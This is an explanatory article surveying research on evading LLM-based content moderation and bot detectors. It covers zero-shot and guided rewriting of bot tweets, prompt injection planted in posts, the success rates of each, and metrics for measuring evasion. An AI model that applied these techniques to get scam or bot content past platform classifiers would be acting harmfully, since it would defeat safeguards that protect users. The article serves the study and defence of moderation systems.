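# Rewriting text to evade language-model classifiers, and how success depends on the target model's capability

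## How a language model classifies text and what counts as evasion

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next. This ability also lets it classify text. Given a message and a question about it, the model can output "spam" or "not spam", and companies now use such outputs when deciding which posts, accounts and adverts to allow. Evasion by rewriting means trying to get a harmful text past such a classifier by changing its wording while keeping its purpose. The attacker usually uses another language model to do the rewording. The model that classifies the text is called the target model, and the one that rewords it for the attacker is called the rewriting model.

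Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the largest public case. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI already did half of the company's content review in June 2026. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* (The Decoder), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Meta wants language models to take over more than 90 percent of human moderation requests for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta also intends to use these systems to reduce scams and block fake celebrity accounts, while people keep making the critical decisions, such as those on appeals against account closures (Mediafax, *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*). In Meta's own tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. But Dupré (2026), in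 *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays staff complaints that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down harmless posts. Both the test results and the complaints concern ordinary errors, and an average error rate doesn't show how well the systems handle text written specifically to get past them. Appeals don't correct those failures either, because nobody appeals when a scam post stays up.

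Google uses its Gemini models to screen ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads* (2026) reports that Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up from 5.1 billion the year before, and suspended about 25 million advertiser accounts. Google claims in its *Ads Safety Report* that it stopped over 99 percent of violating ads before anyone saw them and cut wrongful suspensions by 80 percent. The remaining 1 percent or less could still be as many as 83 million ads, counting only those Google eventually caught.

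### From prompt to label

Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, built a detector for bots, meaning automated Twitter accounts that mimic people. Its prompt, which is typical of its kind, first instructs the model to act as an expert in bot detection and answer with one word, human or bot. It then gives the account's metadata, including its follower count, creation date, verified status and self-description, followed by the text of all its tweets. The paper's worked example is SpaceX's account, with 12.6 million followers, a creation date in 2009 and a couple of retweets of Elon Musk. The prompt ends by asking the question again, a repetition researchers call the sandwich technique. This brings the model back to its task after the long account history.

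The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Orenstein and Birman set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to zero, so the model always returned the most probable token. Ordinary code turns that word into a label and can reject any answer other than the two allowed. The instruction, metadata and tweets reach the model as one continuous string, much of which the bot's operator wrote.

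A one-word answer doesn't show how close the decision was, so Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), who built an earlier set of LLM bot detectors in *What Does the Bot Say?*, used the probability of the token "human" or "bot" as a score. The scores were only moderately trustworthy, differing from actual accuracy by around 20 percentage points on average. Several vendors now sell models that return a probability for every option as their normal output. With a score, an operator can choose how suspicious an account must look before the system acts.

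### Prompted and fine-tuned classifiers

The detector just described is a prompted classifier. Someone describes the task in words, perhaps with a few labelled examples, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) don't change. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights until the model's outputs on labelled examples match the labels.

A platform that moderates by prompting a language model can change its policy by editing the prompt, without retraining the model, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes. But the wording of the prompt can change the verdicts. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on ten wordings of the same safety question. The model scored 72.3 on average and 85.6 with the best wording for each dataset. Fine-tuned models need good labels, which are expensive, and they often fail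 on rules they were not trained on, as *CHAIRO* (2026) notes in its review of moderation methods.

Whether a prompted or a fine-tuned classifier is more accurate depends on the labels. Feng and colleagues report that fine-tuning an early ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled examples improved accuracy by 34.7 percent over putting 16 in the prompt. When the detector used only an account's posts, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 56.6 to 76.7 percent. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested a newer model in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* They took 46 test sets from published papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial classification model that needs only a prompt. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of them. It did so on five of the six sets with just two labels, but on only four of the 38 where the original method had trained on the dataset's own labels.

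The most common reason for falling short was a labelling convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, the annotators filed posts promoting hate groups under "Incitement to Violence". Jev applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. Fine-tuning an open model on 500 labelled examples closed a median 97 percent of the gap to the papers' methods, and using the same examples to improve Jev's questions and calibrate its answers closed 72 percent. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Prompted models generally did as well as fine-tuned ones, but they did worse than most fine-tuned models where the labels followed specific guidelines.

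A prompted model relies on traits commonly associated with bots, which anyone trying to evade it can guess at. A fine-tuned model also relies on regularities in its training data, which an outsider may not know.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Orenstein and Birman tested their detector on 1,000 bots and 1,000 human users. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, as the classifier and no attack under way, their published rates correspond to these counts:

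| | Labelled "bot" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actual bots | 993 | 7 |
| 1,000 actual humans | 177 | 823 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, here 993 out of 1,000, or 0.993. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags, 177 out of 1,000, or 0.177. Accuracy is the share of all items it gets right: 993 plus 823, out of 2,000, which gives 0.908. (That is far better than Feng and colleagues managed with prompting alone on accounts from the same collection, though with other models and a different sample, so a prompted detector's accuracy is clearly not a fixed quantity.)

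Accuracy alone can be misleading. On the same accounts, Mistral-7B labeled nearly everyone human and caught only 45 in every 1,000 bots, but its accuracy was 0.52, about what random guessing would score.

The FPR also matters more in practice than on a balanced test. If 5 percent of a platform's 100,000 accounts are bots, a detector with the rates in the table catches 4,965 of the 5,000 bots but also flags 16,815 human accounts. More than three quarters of the accounts it flags therefore belong to humans.

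When an attacker rewrites only the harmful items, the legitimate ones stay as they were, and so should the FPR. On a test set with equal numbers of both,

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2,

so with the FPR fixed, accuracy falls by exactly half as many points as the TPR. One of Orenstein and Birman's attacks shows this cleanly. It cut Llama's TPR from 0.993 to 0.123, a loss of 87 points, while the FPR stayed at 0.177. Accuracy went from 0.908 to 0.473, a loss of 43.5. A headline about a 43-point fall in accuracy thus describes a detector that has gone from missing seven bots to missing 877. That attack was a prompt injection. In their rewriting runs the FPR moved too, by up to about six points, and there the rule holds only roughly.

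The factor of one half comes from the balanced test set. In general, accuracy falls by the drop in TPR multiplied by the harmful share of the items. On the imagined platform with 5 percent bots, the same drop in TPR would lower accuracy by little more than four points, and an operator who tracked only accuracy might not notice.

### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

The attacker controls the text, and often little else. Feng and colleagues point out that follower counts and creation dates are hard to fake, whereas a language model can reword posts at will, so a bot detector still has some evidence that rewriting cannot change. According to Sharma, who runs ads safety at Google, in *Google Ads Safety Report 2025 年版のハイライト*, the company's ad-screening models also use such evidence, weighing the account's age and patterns of behaviour along with the advert. Sharma also claims that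 the models catch content designed to evade detection, but this is a company's description of its own product. A filter that takes only the message as input lacks this additional evidence.

The attacker cannot see the model's weights or internal probabilities, and sees at most the final label. Security researchers call this black-box access. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), a study of LLM-written attacks on spam, hate-speech, toxicity and fake-news classifiers, allows that the attacker may not even know which model they are trying to evade. This is realistic because a platform can change models without users seeing it directly. The Decoder reports that Meta had been moderating with Google's Gemini and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark.

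Whether the attacker sees the classifier's verdicts depends on the service. Google can now block a harmful ad as soon as the advertiser submits it, according to the trade site PPC Land, and the advertiser can then change the ad and try again. Shadow-banning reveals much less, because the platform limits who sees a post without telling the person who wrote it. Even then, the attacker can practise on another model and hope that the result carries over, which it often does. When Sultana and colleagues took texts that had fooled one model and gave them to classifiers not used in the attack, between 68 and 100 percent fooled those too, depending on the task.

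An attack succeeds on an item when the classifier catches the original and passes the altered version. Orenstein and Birman write this as a condition on a detector D, which returns 1 for a bot and 0 for a human. If P is the prompt containing a bot account's original content and P′ is the prompt containing its altered content, the attack succeeds when D(P) = 1 and D(P′) = 0. The seven bots that Llama missed from the start therefore don't count as successful attacks, because Llama misclassified them before any rewriting. Sultana and colleagues accordingly attacked only items that the target model had classified correctly. The altered text must also still serve the attacker's purpose, so removing the scam from a scam message does not count as evasion.

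### Rewriting is not prompt injection

Suppose a bot promotes a fake investment scheme in capital letters, with a string of hashtags and the same link in every post. Its operator could have a language model rewrite each post as a casual remark from someone who tried the scheme and liked it. This is content manipulation, which changes the text being classified without adding any message to the classifier. Alternatively, the operator could leave the posts unchanged and add a line telling any system that reads them not to label the account a bot. This is prompt injection, which Orenstein and Birman call "LLM manipulation". It can work because the model receives its instructions and the attacker's text in the same string and may follow the attacker's text instead.

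Defences against injection try to separate commands from data. Developers can put markers around the user's text, repeat the real task after it, or tell the model to ignore any instructions it contains. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o, its flagship model of 2024, to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the user's input. These defences may not stop a rewrite, because a rewritten post contains no instructions to ignore. Even a model that follows the operator's instructions perfectly will still classify the account using text the attacker has changed.

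Sultana and colleagues measured both kinds of attack on the same tasks. Injection succeeded against GPT-4o in 0 to 6 percent of cases, while rewriting guided by feedback from the target model succeeded in 25 to 97 percent, depending on the task and the method. They also tested a simple defence in which a language model screens each input for signs of an attack. It caught every injection but missed 92 to 100 percent of the rewrites. Injection succeeded against the other target model, Llama-3-70B, in 38 to 100 percent of cases, so the resistance to injection was specific to GPT-4o and its training. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones may resist either attack better, but a good score on injection tests is not evidence that a model resists rewriting.

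## Zero-shot rewriting step by step in bot detection

In 2024 Feng and colleagues tried four ways a bot operator could use a language model to rewrite a bot's text and get past a detector. The simplest is zero-shot rewriting, in which the operator asks the model, in one request, to make the text sound as if a genuine user had written it. In the other three, the model also gets examples of genuine users' writing, a summary of how bots and humans write differently, or scores from a bot classifier.

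### One account, before and after

One example is an account that had 16,596 followers and followed 16,944 accounts. It had posted 49,757 tweets in four years, about 34 a day, and was not verified. Its profile description was a string of short phrases that began with a claim to have supported Trump since day one, then mentioned a first vote for Reagan, and ended with four hashtags.

The operator starts by choosing what to rewrite. Feng and colleagues' prompts take the profile description, while Orenstein and Birman worked on tweets and sent them to the rewriting model one at a time. The operator passes the text to the model along with the request and gets a new version back. In this case the short phrases became a paragraph of full sentences by a proud conservative with warm memories of Trump Tower. The political message, the Reagan vote and all four hashtags survived. (The new version also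 has the author riding the Trump Tower escalator together with Trump, which the original never claimed.)

The operator then publishes the rewritten text instead of the original. A real operator would rewrite tweets before posting them, since the platform already has a record of older ones. The experiments imitate this by rewriting the existing text of known bots.

Everything else about the account stays as it was, including the follower counts and the 34 tweets a day. In a slightly simplified form of Orenstein and Birman's notation, the detector's prompt before the attack is

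P = I ⊕ M ⊕ T ⊕ S,

where I is the instruction, M the metadata, T the account's text and S the closing question, and ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. Rewriting swaps T for T′:

P′ = I ⊕ M ⊕ T′ ⊕ S.

The detector classifies P′ from scratch and has no earlier version to compare it with.

The operator needs only a language model and the bot's own text. The operator doesn't have to query a classifier, collect labelled data or know which model the platform uses. Orenstein and Birman think many real attackers will choose this method because it requires no knowledge of language models, machine learning or computer science. It also needs little hardware. They report running all their experiments on a single computer with an Apple M3 processor and 36 GB of memory. But the operator can't tell from the procedure whether a rewrite worked.

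The unchanged metadata limited the attack, at least for some detectors. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) trained conventional classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts. One used only the account's history and profile data, such as its age, follower counts and username structure. Another used only features of the text. Katyal then imitated a language model's rewriting by applying rules to the bots' tweets, which gave them fewer links, hashtags and mentions, normal capitalization and no repeated exclamation marks.

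After these changes, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random bot a higher score than a random human, so 0.5 is guessing.) The account-history classifier, which had scored 0.977 in cross-validation, hardly changed because it doesn't use the text. Katyal notes that a real language model would change phrasing and vocabulary too, so the text classifier's AUC would probably fall further.

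A language model that reads metadata and text in one prompt provides no such guarantee. No one specifies how much weight it should give each, so a friendly, varied set of tweets could outweigh a suspicious follower count.

### Small losses for fine-tuned detectors

Feng and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,183 Twitter accounts, with Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT (in its GPT-3.5 version) as rewriting models. Their best detector consisted of five fine-tuned copies of ChatGPT that voted on each account. One read the metadata, one the text and one both, while the remaining two read about the accounts that the user followed or that followed the user. For comparison they included two older detectors: BotPercent, which combines several conventional models, and BotRGCN, which analyses the network of who follows whom. Zero-shot rewriting changed their accuracy as follows:

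| Detector | Before rewriting | After rewriting by Llama 2 70B | After rewriting by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, all five voting | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.896 |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, text and metadata only | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| BotPercent | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.680 |
| BotRGCN | 0.737 | 0.735 | 0.719 |

The five-way vote lost at most 1.4 points, or about 17 accounts, and only about four accounts when ChatGPT did the rewriting. The single detector that read both text and metadata improved when ChatGPT did the rewriting. Across all their manipulations, Feng and colleagues found that ChatGPT-based detectors performed better against ChatGPT's edits than against Llama 2's, and suggest that a language model may recognise traces of its own writing.

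BotPercent's losses are harder to interpret. The table gives its starting accuracy as 0.755, but elsewhere in the paper Feng and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.845 for BotPercent and 0.755 for a different detector, so the table's figure may be a copying error. If 0.845 is right, zero-shot rewriting lowered BotPercent's accuracy by 13 to 16.5 points, rather than 4 to 7.5.

Feng and colleagues also had the language models choose accounts for each bot to follow or unfollow, and combined these changes with rewriting. Averaged over all the manipulations, they report that accuracy dropped by 10.9 percent for BotPercent, 7.7 percent for BotRGCN and 2.3 percent for the ChatGPT vote. The first two figures are relative to the starting accuracy, but the third is in percentage points. In percentage points, the drops are 8.2, 5.7 and 2.3. The gap is then smaller, but the fine-tuned ChatGPT detector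 still lost less than half as much accuracy as either of the others. Its lowest accuracy was 0.850, after Llama 2 had rewritten the text with feedback from a classifier.

The study's headline result, a drop of up to 29.6 percent in detector performance, came after Llama 2 edited the bots' follow lists and left their text unchanged. BotRGCN's F1 score (a measure that combines the TPR with the share of flagged accounts that really are bots) fell from 0.766 to 0.539. However, the University of Washington, where several of the researchers work, wrote in its public summary that the strategies cut detectors' effectiveness by as much as 30 percent, "particularly rewriting the bots' posts".

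An attack can also make a detector's confidence less reliable, even when its labels are correct. When Feng and colleagues combined classifier-guided rewriting with edited follow lists, the gap between the ChatGPT detectors' confidence and their accuracy grew by 28.4 percent on average. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would then have a less reliable way to identify them.

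To check whether the rewrites preserved the bots' messages, Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar each one was to the original on a four-point scale. GPT-4 generally rated the content as similar, but the paper's printed examples are less reassuring. One bot described itself in Spanish, and the zero-shot rewrite was in English. If that bot was meant to reach Spanish speakers, the rewrite failed even if the detector labels the bot human. The models also used the word "regular" suspiciously often when asked to sound like ordinary people, which future detectors could look for.

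The losses may have been small partly because so little text changed. Feng and colleagues write about rewriting posts, but the prompts in their appendix rewrite the profile description, which their text detector's prompt also contains. The vote also included a detector that received no text, and all five detectors had been fine-tuned on labelled accounts. None of this applies to a detector that is only prompted and is given hundreds of tweets, all of them rewritten.

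### Whole tweet histories against prompted detectors

Orenstein and Birman tested that case on accounts from TwiBot-20, the dataset that Feng and colleagues had also used. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021, *TwiBot-20*) collected it between July and September 2020, starting from prominent accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport and moving outwards along follow links. Five paid annotators judged each account, looking for signs such as unoriginal tweets, repeated tweets, irrelevant links and highly automated activity. Where fewer than four of the five agreed, the researchers messaged the account and, if necessary, examined it themselves.

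This labeling process affects a rewriting test in two ways. First, most of the signs that the annotators looked for are in the text, where rewriting can change them. If a bot posts the same sentence fifty times, the repetition may no longer be obvious after a model rewrites the posts. Second, the researchers counted every verified account as human, so a detector that does the same is never wrong about those accounts in this dataset, and rewriting the posts doesn't remove the badge. The badge is weaker evidence on today's platform, which sells verification.

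Orenstein and Birman drew their 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans at random from this dataset. Besides Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they used Gemma-7B, an open Google model of similar size. They used each model both as the target and as the rewriter, giving nine pairings for every kind of rewriting.

According to the paper, the accounts had more than 3 million tweets in total, and almost 200,000 went to the rewriting models. The larger figure can't be right if the tweets came only from TwiBot-20, which holds at most 200 per account, or 400,000 for 2,000 accounts. The smaller figure is about what 1,000 bots would have at 200 tweets each, so Orenstein and Birman probably rewrote nearly everything the bots had posted and left the detector with little original evidence except the metadata.

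The clean rates and the TPR after zero-shot rewriting were:

| Target model | Clean TPR | Clean FPR | TPR, rewritten by Llama | TPR, rewritten by Gemma | TPR, rewritten by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.993 | 0.177 | 0.677 | 0.851 | 0.783 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.865 | 0.080 | 0.309 | 0.446 | 0.264 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.046 |

After rewriting, Llama missed between 149 and 323 bots in 1,000, up from seven. Gemma missed between 554 and 736, up from 135, so more than half of the bots evaded it in every pairing. In the earlier study, zero-shot rewriting with the same kind of plain request had a far smaller effect on the fine-tuned detectors.

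Mistral's results are almost no evidence about robustness, because it detected hardly any bots before the attack. It detected twice as many after Gemma rewrote their tweets, but still fewer than one in ten.

A poster by Orenstein and Birman on the same study lists lower clean TPRs, 0.872 for Llama and 0.734 for Gemma, but the accuracies printed next to them fit the paper's TPRs instead. Rewriting may not explain all of Llama's loss, since its clean TPR was only 0.84 when Orenstein and Birman repeated the baseline about six months later. Gemma's loss is too large for a similar shift to explain.

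Llama did worst at detecting tweets it had rewritten itself, which surprised Orenstein and Birman. Feng and colleagues had seen the opposite with ChatGPT. All three detectors, including Gemma, did best on Gemma's rewrites, because Gemma was the weakest rewriter in the zero-shot test. On this evidence, a platform can't count on its model to recognise its own style.

The best rewriter was Mistral, the model that was useless as a detector. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, its rewrites reduced Llama's accuracy to 0.812 and Gemma's to 0.561, while Gemma's rewrites left them at 0.894 and 0.630. An attacker therefore doesn't need a model that can tell bots from humans, because writing a believable tweet is a different skill, and a small free model was good enough at it.

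### Llama and Gemma rank the attacks differently

Orenstein and Birman compared zero-shot rewriting with three guided kinds. Few-shot rewriting adds sample tweets, feature-guided rewriting directs the model to traits such as sentiment and topic, and classifier-guided rewriting uses a bot classifier's feedback. These are the detectors' mean accuracies over the three rewriting models:

| Kind of rewriting | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
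|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.908 | 0.893 | 0.520 |
| Zero-shot | 0.810 | 0.638 | 0.527 |
| Few-shot | 0.893 | 0.635 | 0.547 |
| Feature-guided | 0.825 | 0.574 | 0.509 |
| Classifier-guided | 0.857 | 0.573 | 0.575 |

(Some of these published means differ by up to about a hundredth from what the individual results give, but the order stays the same.)

Zero-shot rewriting reduced Llama's accuracy the most, and extra guidance made the attack less effective. Guidance helped against Gemma, where feature-guided and classifier-guided rewriting each reduced accuracy by about 32 points, compared with about 25 for zero-shot. Zero-shot and few-shot rewriting were about equally effective against Gemma, with a difference of 0.003, or about five accounts in 2,000.

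Orenstein and Birman call zero-shot rewriting the most effective attack against Llama, their strongest bot detector. That is true on average, but the result depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Llama's lowest accuracy in any rewriting test was 0.749, against feature-guided rewriting by Mistral, which left a TPR of 0.648. The best zero-shot attack, by Llama itself, left an accuracy of 0.764 and a TPR of 0.677. An attacker who could choose any rewriting model and method would do better with Mistral's guided rewriting, which got 29 more bots in every 1,000 past the detector than the best zero-shot attack.

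The means point the other way because of Gemma's results as a rewriter. Its feature-guided rewrites hardly worked on Llama, whose accuracy afterwards was 0.925, higher than with no attack. (Llama caught slightly fewer bots than in the clean test, but it also flagged fewer humans.) Without Gemma as a rewriter, Llama's mean accuracy would be 0.790 under zero-shot rewriting and 0.770 under feature-guided rewriting, which reverses the order. Because the order depends on one of three rewriting models, it isn't a firm result. The results do support a more modest conclusion, which is probably more worrying for a platform, that a single plain request lowers Llama's accuracy about as much as the more elaborate methods do.

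Orenstein and Birman don't say that better detectors are easier to evade, and the claim about the strongest model isn't evidence for it. They describe Llama as the most robust of the three models against rewriting, with a loss of about 10 percent compared with about 35 percent for Gemma, and they leave the effect of model size to future work. Their experiment couldn't test this either way, because Mistral barely works as a detector and the clean accuracies of the other two differ by only 1.5 points.

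Llama also wrongly flagged more than twice as many humans as Gemma in the clean test. A detector that labels accounts as bots this readily will tend to keep catching bots after their tweets become more convincing, but it also flags more legitimate users. Llama's smaller losses therefore don't necessarily mean that it was better at telling rewritten bots from humans.

The largest number in the paper's abstract, a reduction in accuracy of up to 48 percent, comes from prompt injection, not rewriting. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.421 when the bots' tweets contained an instruction meant to keep it from completing the task. The largest loss from rewriting was 39 points, when feature-guided rewriting by Mistral reduced Gemma's accuracy from 0.893 to 0.501, about the same as guessing. Gemma then detected 65 in 1,000 bots.

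Under Orenstein and Birman's three kinds of injection, Llama scored between 0.421 and 0.569, Gemma between 0.461 and 0.471, and Mistral between 0.505 and 0.620. Llama and Gemma were about equally vulnerable to the most damaging injections, even though rewriting hurt Gemma much more. Orenstein and Birman observed that Mistral tended to both carry out the injected instruction and answer the original question.

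### How typical the clean baseline is

Llama's clean accuracy of 0.908 is remarkably high for a small model with no training for the task. One possible reason is that its training data included the labels from TwiBot-20. On their poster, Orenstein and Birman acknowledge this possibility, since the dataset appeared in 2021 and the models were trained in 2023 and 2024. They argue that the relative effect of the attacks remains valid whatever the baseline.

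If a model had partly memorised the bots' tweets, rewriting would remove the memorised wording along with the suspicious style, so the measured drop in detection performance would be larger than for a bot the model had never seen. Memorised usernames would make the drop smaller, because they stay in the prompt and could still identify the bot after every tweet has been rewritten. Testing on accounts created after the models were trained would avoid both problems.

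In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta and colleagues (2026) tested prompted detectors on accounts that were new in this sense. Their bots used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adapt their behaviour on an experimental platform with human participants. Llama 3.1's accuracy was 0.530 with 8 billion parameters and 0.481 with 70 billion. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model detected 95 percent of the bots, but only by labelling almost everyone a bot. Mistral-7B detected 8.7 percent, so Orenstein and Birman's prompt isn't the only one that leads a model to label nearly everyone human.

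These detectors followed Feng and colleagues' method, and bots that adapt are harder to detect than the Twitter bots of 2020, so the results don't show that Llama's 0.908 was wrong. They do show that a prompted detector can be close to guessing before any text is rewritten. Rewriting can do very little to worsen such a detector's performance, so a small measured loss wouldn't be evidence that the detector is robust.

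Fine-tuning on the new bots raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 0.684. La Gatta and colleagues didn't test whether that improvement would hold after rewriting. No one appears to have published a test of zero-shot rewriting against a bot detector that uses a language model from 2025 or 2026.

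## How evasion is measured and why the measure can change the ranking of models

When researchers count how many harmful texts get past a classifier after rewriting, they have to decide whether each text is still harmful, because a classifier that passes a harmless text has made no mistake. They also have to decide which rates to compare before and after the attack. In Orenstein and Birman's bot experiment, this choice determines whether Llama or Gemma looks easier to evade.

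### Whether a rewrite keeps its label

A rewrite is label-preserving if the original label is still correct afterwards. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) notes that labels are easier to preserve with images, because a little noise hardly changes what people see, whereas a small change to a sentence can reverse its true label. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes an attack that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A sentiment classifier that then switches from negative to positive is correct, but a simple count of changed predictions would record a successful attack.

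How serious this problem is depends on what the label describes. A bot label describes who runs the account, so rewriting a post doesn't change the correct label. If a language model turns a bot's shouted investment advert into a casual remark, a program still runs the account.

A spam label depends mostly on what the message tries to get from its recipient. "URGENT! You have won a £500 voucher, call this premium-rate number today" would still be spam if it were rewritten as "Hi, we're still holding your £500 voucher, give us a ring on this number when you have a minute". If the rewriting model drops the phone number, the message can't cost anyone money, so the spammer gains nothing.

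Sultana and colleagues tested two attacks that rewrite spam. In the simpler one, the rewriting model got the same fixed instruction in every round and was told whether its last attempt had worked. Against Llama-3-70B, this attack succeeded on 74 and 75 percent of the messages in two spam datasets, compared with 64 and 61 percent for the more elaborate one. But when they read the simpler attack's rewrites, they found that many were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, so some of its lead may come from messages that were no longer spam.

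Changing the tone of hate speech can also change its correct label. A post that calls an ethnic group vermin and demands its expulsion could be rewritten as "These people don't belong here and should leave," which is more polite but still hateful. It could also be rewritten as "I think immigration is too high," which is a political opinion that a moderator would be wrong to remove as hate speech.

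In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite hateful posts to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning. An attacker might ask for much the same thing, but Yuan and colleagues call it detoxification and label the results non-hateful. An evasion study that kept the original labels for these rewrites would count a classifier as wrong whenever it judged one non-hateful. Some of the posts probably can't be detoxified at all. In the earlier project whose method Yuan and colleagues followed, human annotators could not find a way to make every text non-toxic without changing its meaning.

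For misinformation, the main risk is that rewriting makes the claim too vague to be false. "The vaccine killed 4,000 people in its first week" keeps its label when rewritten as "Within seven days, 4,000 people had died from the vaccine", but not as "Some people have reported worrying reactions to the vaccine", which may well be true.

A rewrite can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives the example of a sentence marked as propaganda in its dataset, which begins "Despite the hysteria of the left". The attack changed "Despite" to "Given", which alters the logic of the sentence, but the label still fits because "hysteria" is just as loaded as before. Because meaning and label can differ in this way, *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*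 (2022) asked its 60 volunteer raters about each separately.

A better classifier can look worse if researchers ignore whether rewriting changed a post's true label. If a language model rewrites 100 hateful posts and 40 of them are no longer hateful, a perfect classifier passes those 40 and flags the other 60. A crude one flags all 100 because each still names the targeted group. Researchers who assume that all 100 are still hateful will report an evasion rate of 40 percent for the perfect classifier and zero for the crude one. Bot detection avoids this error, which is a good reason to use it for comparing models.

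### Checking similarity

Most studies try to exclude lost labels by requiring the rewrite to be similar to the original. One method compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Yuan and colleagues treated a rewrite as having the same meaning if its similarity to the original was above 0.70, where 1 means identical. They chose this cut-off by looking at a sample of pairs.

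Embedding scores are highest when the text is left unchanged. Yuan and colleagues used a different embedding model to compare detoxification methods. Copying the hateful post unchanged scored 1.00, deleting its toxic words scored 0.96, and GPT-4o-mini's full rewrites scored 0.74.

Another method is to ask a language model whether the two texts mean the same. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge its own rewrites and compared its answers with the results of the embedding cut-off. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.55. GPT-4o-mini failed to rewrite 3,629 of the original 11,905 hateful posts, which left 8,276. The final dataset has the same number of pairs, so the later checks for meaning and toxicity apparently removed none.

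The judge's quality also matters. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B scored dissimilar pairs 1 or 2 and similar pairs 6 or higher, with no scores in between. They set the pass mark at 6. The shortened spam messages passed with high scores, and Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the judge instead.

Human raters can judge whether the original label still applies to an altered text. For *TCAB*, crowd workers rated altered abusive texts from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (strongly toxic), and the researchers counted the label as preserved if the median was above 3. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), a small check on financial sentences found that only 59 percent of the new attack's successful examples kept their true label, compared with 50 percent for the strongest rival attack. An ordinary paraphrasing model preserved every label but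 fooled the classifier far less often.

If an attack changes 80 percent of a classifier's verdicts, but the original label no longer fits half of the altered texts, the real evasion rate is 40 percent. A correction from one paper can't be applied to another, because the share of texts that keep their label depends on the raters' instructions and strictness.

Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, has the same difficulty. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a study whose highest reported success rate, over 80 percent against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, was for requests about political activities. The paper argues that these requests didn't properly represent harmful use, in which case a model that answered them hadn't failed.

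### The BODEGA score

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers, partly to avoid similarity cut-offs. They argue that there is no easy way to choose a minimum similarity that guarantees the label survives. Instead, they give each altered text a score:

BODEGA score = decision changed × semantic similarity × character similarity.

The first factor is 1 if the classifier changed its verdict and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. Character similarity is

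1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text),

where the number of edits is the smallest number of single characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with zeros for the failures.

One of their examples is the false headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" Changing "approaching" to "coming" takes seven edits in a 67-character headline, so the character similarity is 1 − 7/67, or about 0.90. If BLEURT also gives 0.90 and the classifier's decision changes, the score is 0.81.

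Suppose a language model rewrites the whole headline and keeps its meaning equally well, but the character similarity is only 0.30. The score is then 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. An attack that succeeded every time with rewrites like this would score no higher than a one-word attack that succeeded a third of the time. Character similarity is useful for attacks that depend on readers not noticing a swapped letter, but readers of a rewritten post never see the original, so the number of changed characters doesn't matter to them.

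This bias can change which attack comes first. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, used a language model's rewrites in two ways. They either submitted the rewrites directly or broke them up into small edits and tried combinations of those until the verdict changed. For comparison they ran BERT-ATTACK, which swaps single words. These are the results for propaganda detection with BERT, a small language model from 2018, as the fine-tuned target:

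| Attack | Verdicts changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Score without character similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewrites | 56% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.156 | 0.30 |
| Rewrites broken into small edits | 39% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.231 | 0.28 |
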